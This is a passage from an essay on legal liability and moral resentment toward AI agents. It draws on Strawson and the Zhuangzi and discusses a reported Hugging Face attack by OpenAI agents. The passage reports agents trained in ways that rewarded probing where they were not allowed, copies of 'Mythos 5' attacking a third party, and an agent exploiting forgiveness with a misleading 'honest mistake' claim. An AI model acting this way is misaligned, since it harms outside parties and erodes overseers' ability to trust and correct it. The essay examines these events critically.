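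A court could also use a process explanation to find the attack foreseeable, without mentioning what any agent wanted. In this case, OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing where they weren't allowed. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier, which may matter because it suggests that an affordable precaution could have worked. A court would still have to decide how much of this the company should have known in July.

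Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the reports and safeguards that followed the incident. Courts sometimes treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but if every lab had identified the challenge before July, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

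### Resentment and the empty boat

A court can decide who has to pay for a harm without deciding whether it makes sense to be angry with the agent. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that resentment is a response to the attitude others show towards us. If someone steps on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Resentment can be a response to indifference as well as to ill will, so it isn't necessarily a mistake to resent an AI that doesn't hate you.

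Strawson described two ways in which resentment can be out of place. Sometimes the person slipped or didn't know, so the act didn't show the attitude it seemed to show. At other times we can't hold the person to ordinary demands, as with a very young child. We may then take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see them as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". We can fight or even negotiate with a person we see this way, but we can't really quarrel or reason with them.

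The *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text, tells of a man crossing a river when an empty boat bumps into his. Even a bad-tempered man won't get angry. But if someone is in the boat, he will shout at them to steer clear, and by the third shout he will be cursing. The damage is the same in both cases. The story's advice is to empty ourselves so that nobody has reason to be angry with us, but it also describes how anger depends on finding someone to be angry with.

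People who think that agents have no motives would compare a harmful agent to the empty boat in Zhuangzi's parable, which drifts into another boat with no one aboard to be angry at. Unlike that boat, an agent steers around obstacles and answers when we shout, though its answer doesn't prove that it has motives. Even if it has none, we can be angry at the people responsible for it, as the owner of the flour on the barge in Learned Hand's Carroll Towing opinion might have been at whoever left the barge unattended.

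Anger at an agent is most justified when the agent recognises that it will harm someone, is free to stop, and carries on. If it gives that person's interests no weight, it shows the kind of disregard Strawson had in mind. Mythos 5 comes fairly close to this, although the copies that attacked were often not the ones that admitted the harm.

But when we resent someone, we also want them to see what they did, feel bad about it and act differently in future. Rathbun published an apology, but the words were easy to produce. The apology didn't change the model's weights, and unless the agent keeps a record of it and consults it, its next session may begin as if nothing had happened. If agents feel nothing, the apology also expressed no remorse. So rebuking an agent can make sense as a way to change what it does next, but as far as we know, the agent can't respond in all the ways we want from someone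 we resent, while the developer and the operator can.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people harmed by a robot will want to punish someone, but may find that neither the robot nor its makers deserve it. They might then lose faith in the law or pick a scapegoat. In *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), Andrew Rebera asks what part attitudes such as anger can play in helping victims make sense of what happened. On this approach, a victim's anger may be useful even when nobody can justifiably be held responsible. The retribution gap looks small in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's decisions are a reasonable target for blame.

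Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo propose in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) that developers design AI systems to produce emotional reactions in people that suit the systems' real capacities and moral status. An agent that can't be sorry should not apologise in a way that makes people feel they have received an apology. The policy also rules out making a system seem like a mere tool if it has interests that matter. The policy is hard to apply while experts disagree about which systems have such interests, but it at least doesn't let developers choose a design just because it keeps customers happy.

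People who learn to treat everything that answers them as a thing to manage may lose the habit of giving reasons. Agents do sometimes respond to reasons, as when one of OpenAI's agents vetoed another's plan to email a stranger, but someone who only restarts agents and rewords prompts may never find this out. People may also lose the habit of being considerate to one another. Freire and colleagues argue that people who get used to finding human qualities in machines may come to view one another as machines. A manager who spends all day correcting agents that never tire or object could start to expect staff never to tire or object either. This worry is reasonable, but it needs studies that follow people over time.

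Strawson thought we can switch between the two attitudes. We can take the objective attitude even towards ordinary adults for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of being involved, and parents move between the two as a child grows up. People could similarly explain themselves to an agent and listen to its objections while its developer keeps testing and restricting it, whatever the agent says. The testing and restrictions matter because agents can exploit our willingness to forgive, as Mythos 5 did with its "honest mistake".
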